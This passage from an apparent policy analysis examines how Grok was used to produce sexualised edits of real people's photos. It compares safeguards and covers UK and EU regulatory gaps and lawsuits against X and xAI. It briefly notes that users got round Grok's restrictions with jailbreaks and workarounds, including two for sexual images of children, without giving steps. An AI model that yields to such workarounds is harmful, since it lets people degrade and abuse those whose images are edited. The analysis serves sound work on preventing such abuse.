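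| Payment or identity requirements | Casual users drop out, and the rest are easier to trace | Some harmless users can't pay or need anonymity | Moderate for reducing volume, weak for stopping committed abusers |
| Equal safeguards on every surface | Users can't switch to a weaker version of the same product | Adults may lose some lawful uses | Good reasons, but no measured effect |

Making a tool private by default does little to stop people who only want the image and don't need an audience. After X tightened restrictions on Grok's public replies in January, the separate Grok app kept generating explicit images.

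Hiding the request helps only when the wording is hard to guess. Anyone who sees a bikini edit can work out roughly what the user typed, but an elaborate jailbreak is much harder to reconstruct from its output. Hiding requests would also make abuse harder to count. Fontana and colleagues note that Grok's reply alone often isn't enough to identify abuse, because the harm depends on the original post and on what the user asked for.

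A check before posting keeps an abusive picture out of the target's thread and gives bystanders no successful example to copy. The same researchers used an AI model to find abuse, and a company could run something similar on each picture before it appears. Their results give a rough idea of how much else such a check would block. The model flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them as abuse. Used before posting, it would have blocked those 1,526 along with 1,117 others, or about one in 43 of the conversations not confirmed as abuse. Many of the 1,117 were presumably borderline, so blocking them might not be a great loss. The model would also have let through any abuse it failed to recognise.

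The check has to consider more than the latest request. Users often sexualised a photo in small steps that might each look acceptable alone, so Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that cover the whole conversation. Their model compared the original photo with the final one, and a company's check could do the same.

Limits on repeated requests would have suited the New Year surge, when many users typed nearly the same thing. CIR argues that X could easily have detected and blocked these requests. But such a limit takes effect only after a trend has begun. If a system blocks a request once 50 accounts have made it, the first 50 targets get no protection, and later users can change the wording. On 9 January, CIR's analysts found, within 15 minutes, two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children. Fact-checking requests probably repeat a lot too, so the limit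 should depend on what people ask for as well as how often they ask.

CIR also recommends closer review of new accounts that make many sexualised requests. That would help somewhat, but only six of the 20 most prolific accounts in its sample had joined in 2025.

A company can use a delay to look for weaknesses before millions of people do. In Britain, assessing the risks first is partly a legal matter. Ofcom's investigation of X covers whether it updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). But a delay helps only if somebody does the testing. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

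A payment requirement makes it harder for banned users to return, because they need new billing details. CIR concedes that people can get around this by paying in cryptocurrency, but thinks it would still deter casual abusers. Grok's paywall caused outrage, however, because X appeared to be selling the ability to degrade people. Lefkowitz (2026), whose audit of 43 incidents Fontana and colleagues cite, argued that the paywall made money from the feature without addressing the underlying risk. The paywall did reduce the number of images, but abuse continued in February and March, which supports the claim that the risk was not addressed.

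Equal safeguards are meant to prevent users from moving to another version of the same product. When CIR tried Grok's website in January, the site required no login, asked for age only through a tick box, and produced the kind of picture that X had just restricted. Applying X's public rules to the website would also stop adults from making explicit pictures of invented people, which may be lawful. xAI could avoid this by applying one strict rule about real people everywhere and looser rules about invented adults in private. Only xAI could find out how many abusers the strict rule would stop, because it has the records for both X and the website.

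Checks before posting and equal safeguards should reduce abuse whether or not people copy what they see, so a company can adopt them without first settling how much visibility matters. The case for hiding requests depends almost entirely on such copying.

### Private use with audited access

A third arrangement would keep chats hidden from strangers but let independent researchers measure misuse in the company's records. If 3% of the requests in private chats were abusive, researchers would need to read a random sample of only 2,000 to estimate the share at between about 2.3% and 3.8%. The company could remove names and account details first, and researchers could work on its computers so that no conversation left its systems.

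The company's control of the records is a problem. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires very large online platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data, but X's record under that rule isn't encouraging.

In June 2025, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to help it detect accounts promoting nudify apps. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused, saying the application hadn't shown a link to the risks listed in the act. Those risks include gender-based violence, so the objection is hard to take seriously. X had used exactly the same text to reject many other requests. AlgorithmWatch complained in July and later emailed individual staff members, but got no answer.

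Other companies did better under the same law. Apple and Google made it fairly easy to access their app-store data. Meta also offered access, but with burdensome conditions, some of which made it hard to report the abusive material that researchers found.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of this to failures in giving researchers access to data. X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications poorly and limited how much data researchers could get. Its terms also barred researchers from collecting public data themselves, according to Digital Watch's *EU targets X for breaking the Digital Services Act*. The rest of the fine was for X's advertising records and misleading blue checkmarks.

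In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out and must undergo an independent audit. MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) adds that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall. The deadline falls in mid-January 2027, about 19 months after AlgorithmWatch made its request, whereas most of the Grok surge was over in a couple of weeks.

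All of this concerned public posts. A company would have better reasons to withhold private chats, which may contain medical or legal secrets, and researchers couldn't collect them by opening ten accounts. So audited access probably won't work if it depends on the company's goodwill. A regulator would have to be able to make the company grant access within weeks, and someone other than the company would have to choose the sample.

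Regulators can also test a system without seeing anyone's chats. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that Ofcom planned to audit X and Grok on X in February and March 2026, using its own accounts and devices. But such tests can't show how often real users misuse a system.

### Two sets of duties for the same picture

A man in Britain who uses Grok to undress a woman in a photo may be committing an offence whether he does it in a reply on X or on Grok's website. The companies' duties differ in the two cases, however, because the UK's Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography.

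| | Grok's reply on X | A one-to-one chat on Grok's website |
|---|---|---|
| Do the act's illegal-content duties apply? | Yes, because other users can see the picture | Generally not, unless the chatbot searches the internet or users can share the picture with each other |
| Does the act require age checks for pornography? | Yes | Yes |
| Could Ofcom investigate the making of illegal images in early 2026? | It investigated X's handling of the risk | No |

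CIR pointed out this gap in January 2026, and Ofcom confirmed on 3 February that it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

The gap gives companies an incentive to move image editing from public threads to private windows, where they may escape the act's main duties even if people make just as many abusive pictures. Hiding the pictures might reduce copying and humiliation, but companies would also have less legal reason to prevent the rest of the abuse.

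The government promised on 16 February to close the gap, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then gave ministers the power to do so. The act also creates an offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, according to Clyde & Co, another law firm. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes a new duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for failing to comply.

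But the gap was still open in early December 2026. On 8 December, the government began a consultation on bringing more AI services under the Online Safety Act. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the government is consulting on how to close the gap rather than whether to. The consultation ends on 26 January 2027, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport says the government will put regulations before Parliament later that year. The regulations could cover image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf.

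Even if the same duties applied to public and private AI interactions, regulators would find the rules harder to enforce on private ones. Ofcom could demand a company's risk assessment and fine it for breaches, but victims and journalists would still have few privately generated pictures to report.

### Pending cases against X and xAI

Ofcom had not reached a provisional decision on X when it last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) on 14 October. By then it had narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints. It had also found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still see pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom said the problem wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide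 revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing failure, it can ask a court to block the site in the UK.

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X over Grok on 26 January 2026, and it was still pending in early December. The dispute is partly about how far Grok counts as part of X. Under the DSA, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports on these risks mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

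Vergnolle, who studied how Grok and X fit together, argues that all three versions of Grok are either part of X or so closely related to it that X should have assessed them. If the Commission agrees, it could treat the public and private versions more alike than current British law does. If it doesn't, a platform could leave a risky AI tool out of its assessments by presenting it as a separate service.

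An EU ban on AI nudification tools also took effect in the first week of December. It targets the tools themselves, so whether they publish the pictures should matter less. Vergnolle questions whether new bans are the best approach when regulators haven't vigorously enforced existing rules.

Privacy and data-protection law depend less on whether other users can see a picture. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office is investigating both X and xAI over how they used personal data to develop and run Grok. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that Jess Asato, a Labour MP, lodged a High Court claim against xAI in June, alleging misuse of private information and breach of data-protection law. Users had prompted Grok to make sexualised images of her after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. Her claim includes a video that she says showed her being chloroformed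 and prepared for a sexual assault.

Asato wants damages and a formal acknowledgement that xAI acted unlawfully. In the latest reported step, on 28 July, she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. Such an order would apparently cover images Grok makes in private chats as well as those it posts on X.
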